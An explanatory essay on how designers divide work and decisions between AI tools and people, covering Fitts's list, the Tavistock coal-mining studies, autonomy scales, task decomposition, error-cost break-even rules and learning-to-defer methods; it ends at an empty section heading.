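# How designers set the boundary between AI tools and human decisions

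## What it means to set a boundary for an AI tool

An AI tool is a product that a company builds on an AI model for a defined use, such as reading scans, sorting insurance claims or writing software. Some tools only return text or a score, while others, called agents, take actions in other software. The boundary of an AI tool separates what the tool does or decides from what a person does or decides. Every AI tool has a boundary, because if nobody chooses one, it ends up wherever the tool's abilities run out. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a survey of software developers at Microsoft, warn that letting the boundary drift this way can leave developers approving work they no longer understand well enough to judge.

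### Four questions about one coding tool

Suppose a software company uses a coding assistant, and a customer reports that the company's online shop charges tax twice on some orders. The assistant can read the report, find the faulty function, write a correction (a patch) and run the tests. With the right credentials, it could also put the patch into the live shop. This job raises four questions that people who discuss AI tools often treat as one.

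- What can the tool do? Testing settles this. The company might find, say, that the assistant's patch is right in nine cases out of ten.
- What may the tool do? The company can give the assistant the code and the test servers and withhold the credentials for the live shop. The assistant is exactly as able as before.
- Who decides? A person may have to agree before the patch goes live, or the patch may go live by itself once the tests pass.
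- Who answers for the result? If the patch breaks the checkout page for a day, somebody has to explain why, and may lose a bonus, a contract or a lawsuit over it. Accountability, in this sense, means being the person or body that must answer for an outcome and can face sanctions for it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A success rate of nine in ten is relevant to whether the assistant should have the live credentials, but it doesn't settle that question or determine who takes the blame for the patches that fail. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times. That rule changes who decides without changing what the AI tools can do.

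Someone can also be held responsible for a decision without really having made it. The same columnist borrows the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A senior engineer with forty patches to approve before lunch may well be held responsible for decisions that she only nominally made.

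Choudhuri and colleagues ask whether AI should do a task, and to what extent. They leave the question of whether it can to research on trust. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, had already shifted the question from "can" to "should" for software that uses AI. According to them, developers have from the beginning based their decisions on what could be automated, and have often automated as much as the technology allowed.

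### Fitts's list

The question of what machines can do has the longest history. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air navigation and traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and their attempt began the field that human-factors researchers call function allocation. The report's best-known page contains eleven statements, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints in full.

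The list includes six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns in light or sound, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right moment, inductive reasoning, and judgment. Machines appeared better at five things: responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deductive reasoning (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever side performs it better. Later writers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

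Parts of the list are out of date. Fitts and his co-authors wrote in 1951 that nobody had managed to build a machine capable of inductive reasoning, but machine learning is a way to build one. By 2011, De Winter and Dodou could name chess, face recognition and lip-reading among the things computers did better than people under certain circumstances. Fitts and his co-authors did acknowledge that they could not foresee what machines people would one day build. Still, a designer who draws a boundary from such a list today has to expect to redraw it with every new model.

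The text around the list has held up better than the list itself. The report urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. It noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill at flying by hand. It also called for people to have active jobs in the system, because activity keeps them alert and in touch with the situation. Fitts himself came to dislike the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

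### The objection from Dekker and Woods

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and told system developers to stop asking "who does what" altogether. They argued, roughly, that a list of strengths compares a person and a machine one function at a time. A designer who acts on the list moves a function from the person to the machine and expects the rest of the job to stay the same. Critics call this expectation the substitution myth. It fails because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine, which creates a different job with different weak points, and the designer may not have foreseen any of them.

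For example, a developer who writes a patch herself comes to understand the faulty function in the process. When a coding assistant writes the patch, she has to check it without that understanding. The company has automated only the writing, but checking has become harder. There is also more to check. Choudhuri and colleagues describe review, testing and operations absorbing growing volumes of machine-generated work. Comparing whether the developer or the assistant writes better patches would not reveal either effect.

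*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the engineering tradition Fitts helped establish aimed to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with. If that is right, the comparison was never neutral, because it used the machine as the standard.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list on two grounds. The first is that the alternatives, which emphasise teamwork and complementarity between people and machines, are hard to test and do not establish whether a designer should automate a given function. That seems correct, and it is a real drawback. Dekker and Woods want to ask first "How do we make them get along together?", but that question presupposes that somebody has already decided what the machine is there to do. The second ground is that the list works as a rough theory of what organisations do automate, which is mostly routine work, and was never meant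 as an engineering method. This defence preserves the list's scientific reputation but gives up its usefulness to a designer, who wants to know what to do next.

Going through a job function by function and asking whether the person or the tool currently does each one better is still useful, but only as a quick first pass. It can rule out some uses. For example, an assistant that writes bad database migrations shouldn't run them unattended. But when the tool is better at a function, that doesn't settle whether it should be given the function, because the comparison only covers what the tool can do. Researchers are still testing the approach. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested it on a physical task that a person and a robot carry out together. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on a review that treats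 allocation as a search through alternative divisions of the work, each with its own trade-offs. The paper includes the design of people's jobs and the wider importance of trust among these trade-offs.

### What the coal mines added

The same year that Fitts published his list, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of British coal mining that covered much of what the list left out. Trist was a social scientist and Bamforth a former miner. They studied the longwall method, in which machines undercut one long face of coal and conveyors carry the coal away. The work ran in a fixed cycle over three shifts.

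Thirty years later, Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that before mechanisation, small groups of miners had worked on their own and taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. The mechanised longwall method needed many more men at a time. Managers broke the work into single tasks, assigned one man to each, and gave supervisors the coordination that the small groups had done for themselves. The machinery worked as designed, but productivity in the newly nationalised industry failed to rise in step with mechanisation, miners left for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

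Trist and Bamforth also knew of a counterexample in the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where miners used improved equipment in self-managing groups that swapped roles and shifts. These groups had high output and few accidents. The regional coal board objected to any mention of them, so the 1951 paper covers only the conventional longwall.

Later figures on the remedy come from *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall units in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of roles. On the conventional unit, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, and each group was paid for its own task. On the other, which the researchers called composite, 41 men formed one group, rotated between tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

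| | Conventional unit | Composite unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |

Men on the conventional unit spent 32% of their time at the face on work outside the production cycle, most of which one group had created for another. The fillers, who were paid by the ton filled, left an average of 11% of the coal for the next shift to clear. Few men complained, because the next shift got extra pay for clearing it. The cycle ran late even though each group did its own task tolerably well by its own measure.

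The researchers cautioned that they had compared only one pair of units, which can show the direction of a difference but gives little indication of its size. The output figures also rest on their estimates of what each face could have yielded. The units differed in both how the men earned their pay and how they organised the work, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of pay from those of work organisation. But both units used the same machinery, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

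The Tavistock researchers concluded from this work that designers should design the social and technical systems together and look for the best match between them. TheoryHub's *Socio-Technical Theory* uses the usual name for this principle, joint optimisation, and calls the habit it was meant to replace the "technological imperative", under which engineers chose the machinery and the organisation followed from it. *Sociotechnical* now describes any approach that treats the technology and the people, roles and rules around it as one system, and design teams have since turned this approach into working methods. For the coding assistant, this makes the reviewer's job part of the design. A company that paid its developers by the number of AI-written patches and left the checking to a separate team would closely reproduce the fillers' arrangement.

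### A scale with two lines on it

Designers need more levels than "automated" and "manual" to say where a boundary lies. Choudhuri and colleagues use a five-level scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. The scale appears below with the two boundaries they mark on it.

| Level | Suggests | Acts | Decides | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | – | Person | Person | – |
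| 2. Decision support | AI tool | Person | Person | – |
| *Action boundary* | | | | |
| 3. Consensual | – | AI tool, person | Person | – |
| *Decision-making boundary* | | | | |
| 4. Monitored | – | AI tool | AI tool | Person |
| 5. Full automation | – | AI tool | AI tool | – |

At level 2 the coding assistant points to the function that probably causes the double tax, and the developer writes the patch. At level 3 the assistant writes the patch, but it doesn't take effect until she signs off. The action boundary runs between levels 2 and 3, where AI moves from suggesting to producing the work or carrying out the action. At level 4 the patch goes live unless she stops it. The decision-making boundary runs between levels 3 and 4, where a person's sign-off changes from required to optional. At level 5 the patch goes live with little or no human involvement.

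A simple way to tell level 3 from level 4 is to ask what happens if the developer goes on holiday. At level 3 the patches pile up and the shop keeps charging tax twice, while at level 4 they all go live. Neither level is safe in general, because inattention leaves faults unrepaired at level 3 and can let bad patches through at level 4. A designer who describes both as "a human in the loop" hides this difference.

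The five-level scale omits distinctions made by an older ten-level scale, which Mackeprang and colleagues reproduce. The same two boundaries are adjacent on the older scale: at level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. The next three levels differ only in whether the person ever learns what the computer did. The five-level scale combines these six levels into two, so a designer who picks "monitored" still has to decide how the developer learns of the patch and how long she has to stop it. It also gives each task a single level, although a tool might gather information on its own and wait for permission to act on it. Choudhuri and colleagues accepted that limitation because they wanted to compare very different kinds of work on one measure.

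### Who sets the boundary

It would be convenient if one person chose the level. In practice at least five parties each set a part of it.

The model supplier trains the model, sells access to it and shapes what it will refuse to do. Its terms of use can also forbid whole applications. The product designer builds the tool around the model and chooses which actions it can take, where it must stop and wait, and what happens by default. The deploying organisation decides which staff may use the tool, on what, and whose sign-off counts. Amazon's reported rule on senior engineers is an example. A regulator can require human involvement in a class of decisions or prohibit a use outright. The user chooses from the remaining settings and decides how closely to read before agreeing.

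These parties may disagree about the decision-making boundary itself. The Straits Times column, for example, mentions a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, and attributes it partly to the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control.

The designer, the company and the user can each limit what an AI tool does, and in principle the strictest limit applies. A developer cannot give a coding assistant live credentials that her company has withheld, and the company cannot switch on an action that the designer never built. But a user can loosen the boundary without changing any settings. If the developer approves every patch without reading it, a tool documented as level 3 operates very close to level 4 in practice.

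## Dividing work into tasks and decisions

Each level on the five-level scale describes one piece of work, so a designer first has to decide how big the pieces are, and a whole job is too big. An article in Chief Talent Officer, a publication for HR executives, describes a hypothetical HR adviser who gives AI wide latitude in drafting a policy FAQ and very little in a dismissal. Both choices are reasonable, even though her job and her skill with AI are the same in both cases. The author first tried to work out which AI skills each HR role needs, but this approach worked less and less well as more scenarios were considered, because the right amount of AI kept changing with the decision.

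A whole product is also too large a unit for setting the boundary between AI and human decisions. An insurer that says it uses AI in claims processing may mean that software reads the receipts or that software denies claims.

### A lost-luggage claim in seven steps

Suppose a travel insurer builds an AI tool for lost-luggage claims. A traveller fills in a form and uploads her boarding pass, the airline's report on the missing bag and receipts. Until now, a claims handler at the insurer has dealt with everything after that.

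| Step | What the tool could do | What would change if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Extract names, dates, items and prices | The handler would stop seeing the originals, so a misread date would carry through to every later step |
| Checking cover | Compare the claim with the policy's dates, limits and exclusions | The tool's reading of a vague word such as "valuables" would become the insurer's reading for every customer |
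| Estimating the loss | Price each item and deduct for age | The handler would start from the tool's figure instead of forming her own |
| Approving | Order the payment | The traveller would get her money within minutes, and the insurer would bear the cost of wrong payments |
| Refusing | Close the claim without payment | The traveller would bear the cost of wrong refusals, which might come to light only if she objected |
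| Explaining | Write the letter that gives the reasons | The letter might give plausible reasons that played no part in the decision |
| Hearing a complaint | Reread the file and answer the objection | The traveller would be appealing to the same tool that had handled her claim |

The insurer can treat approving and refusing a claim as separate decisions. It could let the tool pay claims by itself and pass every claim the tool would not pay to a handler. The tool would then never refuse anyone, though it would still determine who has to wait for a person.

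The last two steps depend on who did the earlier ones. If a handler refuses a claim and the tool then writes the letter from the file, the letter may give good reasons that were not hers. If the tool skipped a receipt on first reading and then reviews the complaint using only the data it extracted, it will again conclude that the receipt is missing.

Designers have to judge how finely to split the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), which sets out a framework for research that people and AI carry out together, recommends enough detail to tell the consequential judgments apart. By that standard, "checking cover" is still too coarse. Comparing the travel dates with the policy dates is arithmetic, but somebody has to interpret the policy to say whether a wedding dress counts as clothing or as a valuable.

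### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work more generally, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The model was intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

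In the luggage tool, reading the documents is gathering. Checking cover and estimating the loss are analysis, approving or refusing is choosing, and transferring the money or sending the letter is acting. The insurer might let the tool read every document unsupervised but have a handler confirm each estimate. The tool might only suggest whether to pay, then transfer the money with no further human step once the handler has chosen. On the five-level scale those settings are 5, 3, 2 and 5, so the tool has no single level of autonomy, and the average would not match any of the four stages.

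"A person makes the decision" is an incomplete description of this arrangement. The handler chooses whether to pay, but she bases her choice on documents she has not read. Parasuraman and colleagues, and later Dekker and Woods, made the general point that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

Designers still need the list of steps alongside the stages. Approving and refusing both belong to the choosing stage, so a designer who set one level per stage would have to treat them alike, and the insurer has good reason to treat them differently.

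### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that this is a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities.

Five design sketches for one agent illustrate the point. All five use the same model, computer and tools (a browser, code execution and document writing). The request is also the same: help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

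| The user's role | What the agent does | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on the tasks the user hands over | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over any task |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks about sources and direction | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
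| Approver | Does the work and stops only for blockers, such as a login or a consequential action | Says in advance which actions need approval, then agrees or declines |
| Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

A user acting as a consultant helps shape an agent's options, while an approver is asked to confirm a choice the agent has already made. For example, shortly before writing a report, an agent may ask a consultant what she wants from it. An agent working with an approver has already settled on a casual document in bullet points, and asks her to confirm that choice.

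Feng and colleagues sketched these five agents but did not test working versions. Still, their basic claim seems right. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, and can let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may process thousands of sums with nobody watching.

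The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits this claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. But an agent can fail the first round because it isn't good enough, or because its designer made it stop and wait for approval. The test would give both agents the same level, so it doesn't separate an agent's ability from its designer's choices, as Feng and colleagues wanted to do.

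The insurer would need to adjust their roles before using them. One role per agent is too few, because the handler might be an observer while the tool reads documents, an approver for refusals and an operator when a complaint comes in. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a luggage claim, that is arguably the traveller, who has none of the controls in the table. The designer therefore has to work out which role the handler and the traveller each have at each step.

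### A decision inside a preparatory step

The luggage example assumes that the designer can recognise the decisions, but some are made in steps whose names don't suggest a decision. The article in Chief Talent Officer opens with an invented example in which 600 people apply for a job. A screening tool ranks the applicants and removes the 450 it rates weakest from the hiring manager's queue. She reads the other 150 applications, invites eight people to interview and offers one of them the job.

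If one person gets the job, the tool has rejected 450 applicants and the manager 149, though the company can truthfully say that a person made the final decision. In terms of the four stages, ranking applicants is analysis, but removing them is a choice because it takes effect unless somebody steps in. Nobody can step in, because the manager's queue no longer contains the applicants the tool may have wrongly removed.

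The paper sorts AI's influence on a decision into four degrees: assisting, informing, recommending and determining. A tool that ranked all 600 applications and kept them all in the queue would only recommend. In practice, this may differ little from determining, because a manager may never scroll past the first hundred. But she could search the rest and check a sample of them for ranking mistakes.

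Zheng and colleagues distinguish an activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn a contribution into a consequential decision. Authority includes separate powers to propose, approve, redirect and stop. An AI critic may find a flaw in an experiment, for example, but have no power to halt it. According to Zheng and colleagues, an actor who controls which evidence or alternatives other people see can also shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

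The luggage tool could hide a refusal in the same way. Suppose that, as part of document handling, it returns every claim with an unreadable receipt and asks for a better copy. Some travellers no longer have the receipt and give up. The insurer has in effect refused them, though it has no record of a refusal and no handler saw the claims. A designer can look for such cases by asking, at each step, what the next person can no longer see or choose.

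### Who proposes and who selects

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a language model for research and engineering with heavy use of AI agents. They analysed 769 task records from 56 participants. For participants who carried out the tasks, they compared who had proposed an option with who had selected it.

The most common pattern for methods and parameters, at 55.4% of decisions, was for AI to propose and a person to select. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and AI in 9.2%. For goals and scope, people made 93.4% of the final choices, and AI seldom made the proposals.

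Nearly two thirds of the choices that people made about methods (55.4 out of 85.5 percentage points) were selections from what AI had proposed. A designer who looked only at final choices would miss this and conclude that AI had little influence on the project's methods. Whether this matters depends on how people made their selections. A researcher who compares four proposals and rejects three has used her authority in a way that someone who agrees to the only proposal has not, but both cases are counted as human selection.

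The figures have other weaknesses. Participants reported on their own decisions, and people may prefer to remember making the choices themselves. The model's developers ran the study. It covers only one project, whose staff were unusually experienced with agents.

Many of the same researchers ran their agents in modes that skip requests for permission, so that long runs would not stall. In terms of the four stages, they kept the choice of method but stopped approving each action. Guo and colleagues followed the logs of 22 participants for four weeks. The median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5, so each prompt set off more work that nobody had approved step by step.

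### How much work people could hand over

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, take the division into tasks to its largest scale so far. Their Agent Delegability Index, dated October 2026, rates all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US database of occupations, at one of four levels:

- No meaningful role: an agent can neither perform nor noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
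- Augmentation: a person does the task with step-by-step help.
- Partial delegation: an agent carries out substantial parts from a stated goal, but a person still performs at least one essential step or has to review and correct the result.
- Full delegation: a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

The index also records four barriers. A task may need a physical presence, trust built in person, or access to systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. The fourth barrier, accountability, applies where law, licence or liability requires a person to perform the task or sign for it.

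Weighted by employment in 146 countries, tasks that could be at least partly delegated to an AI agent make up 35.2% of the world's task time, and tasks that could be fully delegated make up 2.5%. The 35.2% includes all the time spent on a task if an agent could do a substantial part of it. Counting only the share of each task's time that an agent could take over gives 29.5%. The task weights come from surveys of importance and frequency, not from measured hours.

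The gap between 35.2% and 2.5% is more useful for setting a boundary than either number. If it is roughly right, nearly all the work an agent could take on belongs to tasks in which a person still has something essential to do, so the boundary usually falls within a task. The index also supports the case against setting levels by job. Managers and clerical workers have similar overall scores (81.8% and 78.3% of their task weight is at least partly delegable), but managers have very little fully delegable work, while clerical workers have more than any other group.

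These ratings call for some caution because language models made all of them. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rated every task. They disagreed on about a third of tasks, and in those cases the final rating was the lower of the two. Their weighted kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Despite this seemingly good agreement, the world figure is 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's alone. The wording of the instructions also affected the ratings. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, telling Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools raised the share it rated at least partly delegable from 37.6% to 56.8%.

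Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had planned to check the models' ratings by having three people rate 1,500 tasks each. To save time and money, they instead used a single set of ratings for 300 tasks, which Jiménez Londoño and student helpers produced without seeing the models' answers. These ratings matched the models' level exactly on 71% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.85. Of the 50 tasks that the human raters judged fully delegable, the models rated 42 partially delegable. So people and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the work, but differed on whether somebody still had to check it, which designers need to know.

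A third Claude model, with web search, also largely agreed with the ratings (kappa of 0.87 on the 1,500 tasks). Because all three models come from the same developer, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat this agreement as a check on consistency, not validity.

The raters judged what agents could technically do in October 2026, regardless of what employers do or the law allows, so "delegable" means only that a task could be handed over. Even if the index correctly rated refusing luggage claims as fully delegable, an insurer would still have to decide whether to delegate it.

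### Drawing the system too narrowly

Splitting work into steps can obscure the overall result. The insurer could test the tool's reading, cover checks and estimates separately, find that each works well, and still not know what happens to travellers.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this kind of error the framing trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. A designer falls into it by promising something about a whole system, such as fair treatment, after modelling only the technical part. Their example is the risk score that some US courts use before trial to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge still decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or detain him, and judges do not follow the scores consistently. Some defer to them too readily, some ignore them, and some depart from them in biased ways.

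Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its developer guarantees equal treatment on that basis. Judges follow every recommendation for one group, but for the other they release half of the people the tool recommends detaining. The courts then detain 30 in 100 from the first group and 15 in 100 from the second, although the tool's output is what the developer promised.

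Selbst and colleagues propose defining the system broadly enough to include the people and institutions that act on the tool's output, and judging fairness by the final outcome. A tool designed around one court's habits may not suit the next, which is a drawback for software developers, who value code they can reuse anywhere. Selbst and colleagues accept this drawback because concerns about fairness can differ even between neighbouring jurisdictions.

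The insurer should test the whole process, from the uploaded documents to the payment or refusal letter, including what handlers do with the tool's estimates when they are busy. The test should also count the travellers who gave up when the tool asked for a better copy of a receipt, since a test of the refusal step alone would miss them.

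## Setting the boundary by error rates and costs

Once the insurer has tested the whole process, it knows roughly how often the luggage tool gets a claim wrong. It still has to decide what error rate to accept. That depends on how often a handler would get the same claims wrong, what a mistake costs, and what the handler's time costs.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs C. The tool gets the claim wrong with probability p, and a handler gets it wrong with probability h. The handler's time costs c per claim, and the tool costs almost nothing to run.

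If the tool acts alone, the expected cost of the claim is pC. If the handler takes it, the expected cost is hC + c. The tool should therefore act alone when

pC < hC + c

Dividing by C gives p < h + c/C. The tool can therefore be less accurate than the handler, as long as the gap between their error rates is smaller than the cost of her time divided by the cost of a mistake.

Say that handlers get 3% of claims wrong and that each claim takes 12 euros of their time. The limit then depends on what a mistake costs:

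| Cost of a wrong decision | Permitted gap (c/C) | The tool may act alone below |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 60% | 63% |
| €400 | 3% | 6% |
| €2,000 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| €40,000 | 0.03% | 3.03% |

For a typical 400-euro suitcase, the tool can be wrong twice as often as a handler and still cost less. If the same insurer also covers hospital bills abroad, where a mistake might cost 40,000 euros, the handler's 12 euros hardly matter, and the tool can be wrong only slightly more often than she is before it becomes more expensive.

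Under this rule, high stakes justify a human decision only if the human makes fewer mistakes, although people often assume that high stakes are enough. If the tool were wrong on 2% of hospital claims and handlers on 3%, the tool would decide those claims, even though they are the most expensive. There are several reasons to object to this that don't depend on the average number of errors.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, likewise describe delegation as a bet, in which people weigh the chance of success against the risks and costs of each option. They divide risk into uncertainty, impact and accountability. The rule above represents uncertainty as p and impact as C, but omits accountability.

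They also asked people in the United States how much AI involvement they would want in 100 tasks. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. They were more willing to delegate when they trusted the AI more, but their answers about risk had no statistically significant link to their willingness to delegate, so they were evidently not applying anything like the cost rule. The survey is weak evidence about any particular task today because it collected only about five answers per task, all in 2019.

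### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the designer knows p and h, that every mistake is equally harmful, and that mistakes can be corrected or at least tolerated.

Error rates measured in one place and year may not hold in another. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently alongside the normal work of two London screening services. They had set its threshold (the score above which it recommends calling a woman back for more tests) using scans from 2016. By 2023 the AI still ranked scans from least to most suspicious about as well as before, but that threshold was far too low. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled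 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold after about two weeks, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

The human error rate is often a guess too, because organisations rarely check their staff's decisions as thoroughly as they test a new tool. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers followed 115,973 women for 39 months after screening. The first reader had flagged 43.7% of the cancers found in that time, and the AI flagged 54.1%. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the original scan, so the figures don't mean that readers were careless. Still, a designer who assumes that people are always right will set the wrong limit. In the suitcase example, setting h to zero would halve it from 6% to 3%.

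The assumption that every error costs the same is false for most decisions. A wrong payment costs the insurer 400 euros, while a wrong refusal costs the traveller 400 euros, takes up her time in complaining, and may lose the insurer a customer. If the losses from a wrong refusal total 2,000 euros, the tool may pay a claim when the probability of error is below 6%, but may refuse one only when it is below 3.6%. An insurer that counted only its own money would set a very different limit for refusals, because it saves 400 euros whenever it wrongly refuses someone who doesn't complain. Somebody therefore has to decide whose losses to include in C, because testing the tool cannot determine that.

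A tool's mistakes may also cost more or less than a person's. Suppose the tool is wrong on 2% of claims and each mistake costs 1,500 euros on average, because its rare mistakes are bizarre. Its errors then cost 30 euros per claim. Handlers are wrong on 3% of claims at an average of 400 euros per mistake, which comes to 24 euros per claim once their time is included. The tool therefore costs more, even though it makes fewer mistakes. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) similarly argue for keeping people involved in high-risk tasks even where the AI performs better on average, since people may prevent some of the rare but very costly errors.

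Afroogh and colleagues class a task as low-risk if its errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. The insurer can top up an estimate that was too low, so C is only the cost of the correction and the limit is loose. If the tool wrongly refuses to authorise surgery for a traveller abroad, the insurer can't undo the harm by apologising later. In principle, the rule can account for this with a very large C, but it still treats one disaster as equal to a thousand small losses with the same total, even though many organisations could survive the small losses but not the disaster.

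Software can also repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices. At an error rate of 3%, the handlers and the tool would each get 300 of 10,000 claims wrong. The handlers' mistakes would probably be scattered across different kinds of claim, while the tool might misread one exclusion clause and refuse all 300 travellers it affects.

A designer who cannot estimate error rates and costs may prefer a grid. Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk and complexity, give simple low-risk tasks to the AI alone, and have people lead complex high-risk ones with the AI as a critic. The grid is easy to use, but its advice on intermediate risk is unclear. Drawing on a healthcare study by Dai and Singh, they write that AI should be avoided altogether in uncertain cases of intermediate risk, but they recommend AI assistance for basic financial transactions, which they also class as intermediate.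 A designer who calls a task "intermediate" is still implicitly estimating its error rates and costs.

### Passing on the hard cases

The rule applies to a single claim, while test results usually come as an average over many. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims are easy and the tool gets 1% of them wrong, while the other ten involve handwritten receipts or unusual items and the tool gets 31% of them wrong. Its average error rate is 4%, safely below the 6% limit, so the insurer might let it handle everything. It would do much better to split the claims:

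| Who handles the 100 claims | Expected mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of handlers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers take all | 3.0 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €2,400 |
| The tool takes all | 4.0 | €1,600 | – | €1,600 |
| The tool takes the easy 90, handlers the hard ten | 1.2 | €480 | €120 | €600 |

Deferral is a rule by which the tool passes particular cases to a person. How much this saves depends on whether the tool can recognise the hard cases in advance.

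The classic version is the reject rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition. The machine calculates the probability of each possible answer and gives the most likely one. If the chance that this answer is wrong exceeds a fixed limit, the machine rejects the case and gives no answer. The limit is the cost of rejecting a case divided by the cost of an error. In the luggage example, passing a claim to a handler costs 24 euros (12 for her time and 12 for her expected mistakes) and an error costs 400, so the limit is 6%, the same as before. Chow proved that if the machine's probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases.

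Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejected case, as if the person reviewing it were equally good at all of them. But claims that are hard for the tool may also be hard for people. If handlers got 30% of the ten difficult claims wrong, passing those claims to them would cost 1,320 euros, compared with 1,240 for leaving them with the tool, because the insurer would be paying for reviews that barely improved the result.

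Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in 2018 in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced the name "learning to defer". They trained the model using records of the downstream person's decisions, so that it learns to pass on the cases where that person is likely to do better, which may not be the cases where the model is least confident. Mozannar and Sontag gave a widely used training method in 2020, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their model can output "defer" as well as the possible answers to a case, such as "pay" and "refuse". Training rewards the model for the correct answer, and also for "defer" whenever the human expert was right. They proved that, with enough data, minimising their training loss leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

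Doctors and models seem to be good at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. A decision model that divided patients between the radiologists and the model reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

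CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, made deferral easier to add to an existing product because it doesn't change the diagnostic AI. It uses the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses from past cases to learn the range of scores in which clinicians did better, then sends new cases in that range to a clinician. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But nobody was treated on the basis of these decisions. The clinicians had also read every scan, and they might read differently if they saw only those that were difficult for the AI.

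To use learning to defer, the insurer would also need many claims that both its handlers and the tool had decided, along with the right answer to each. If the handlers change, the division of cases learned from their predecessors' decisions may no longer be the best one.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

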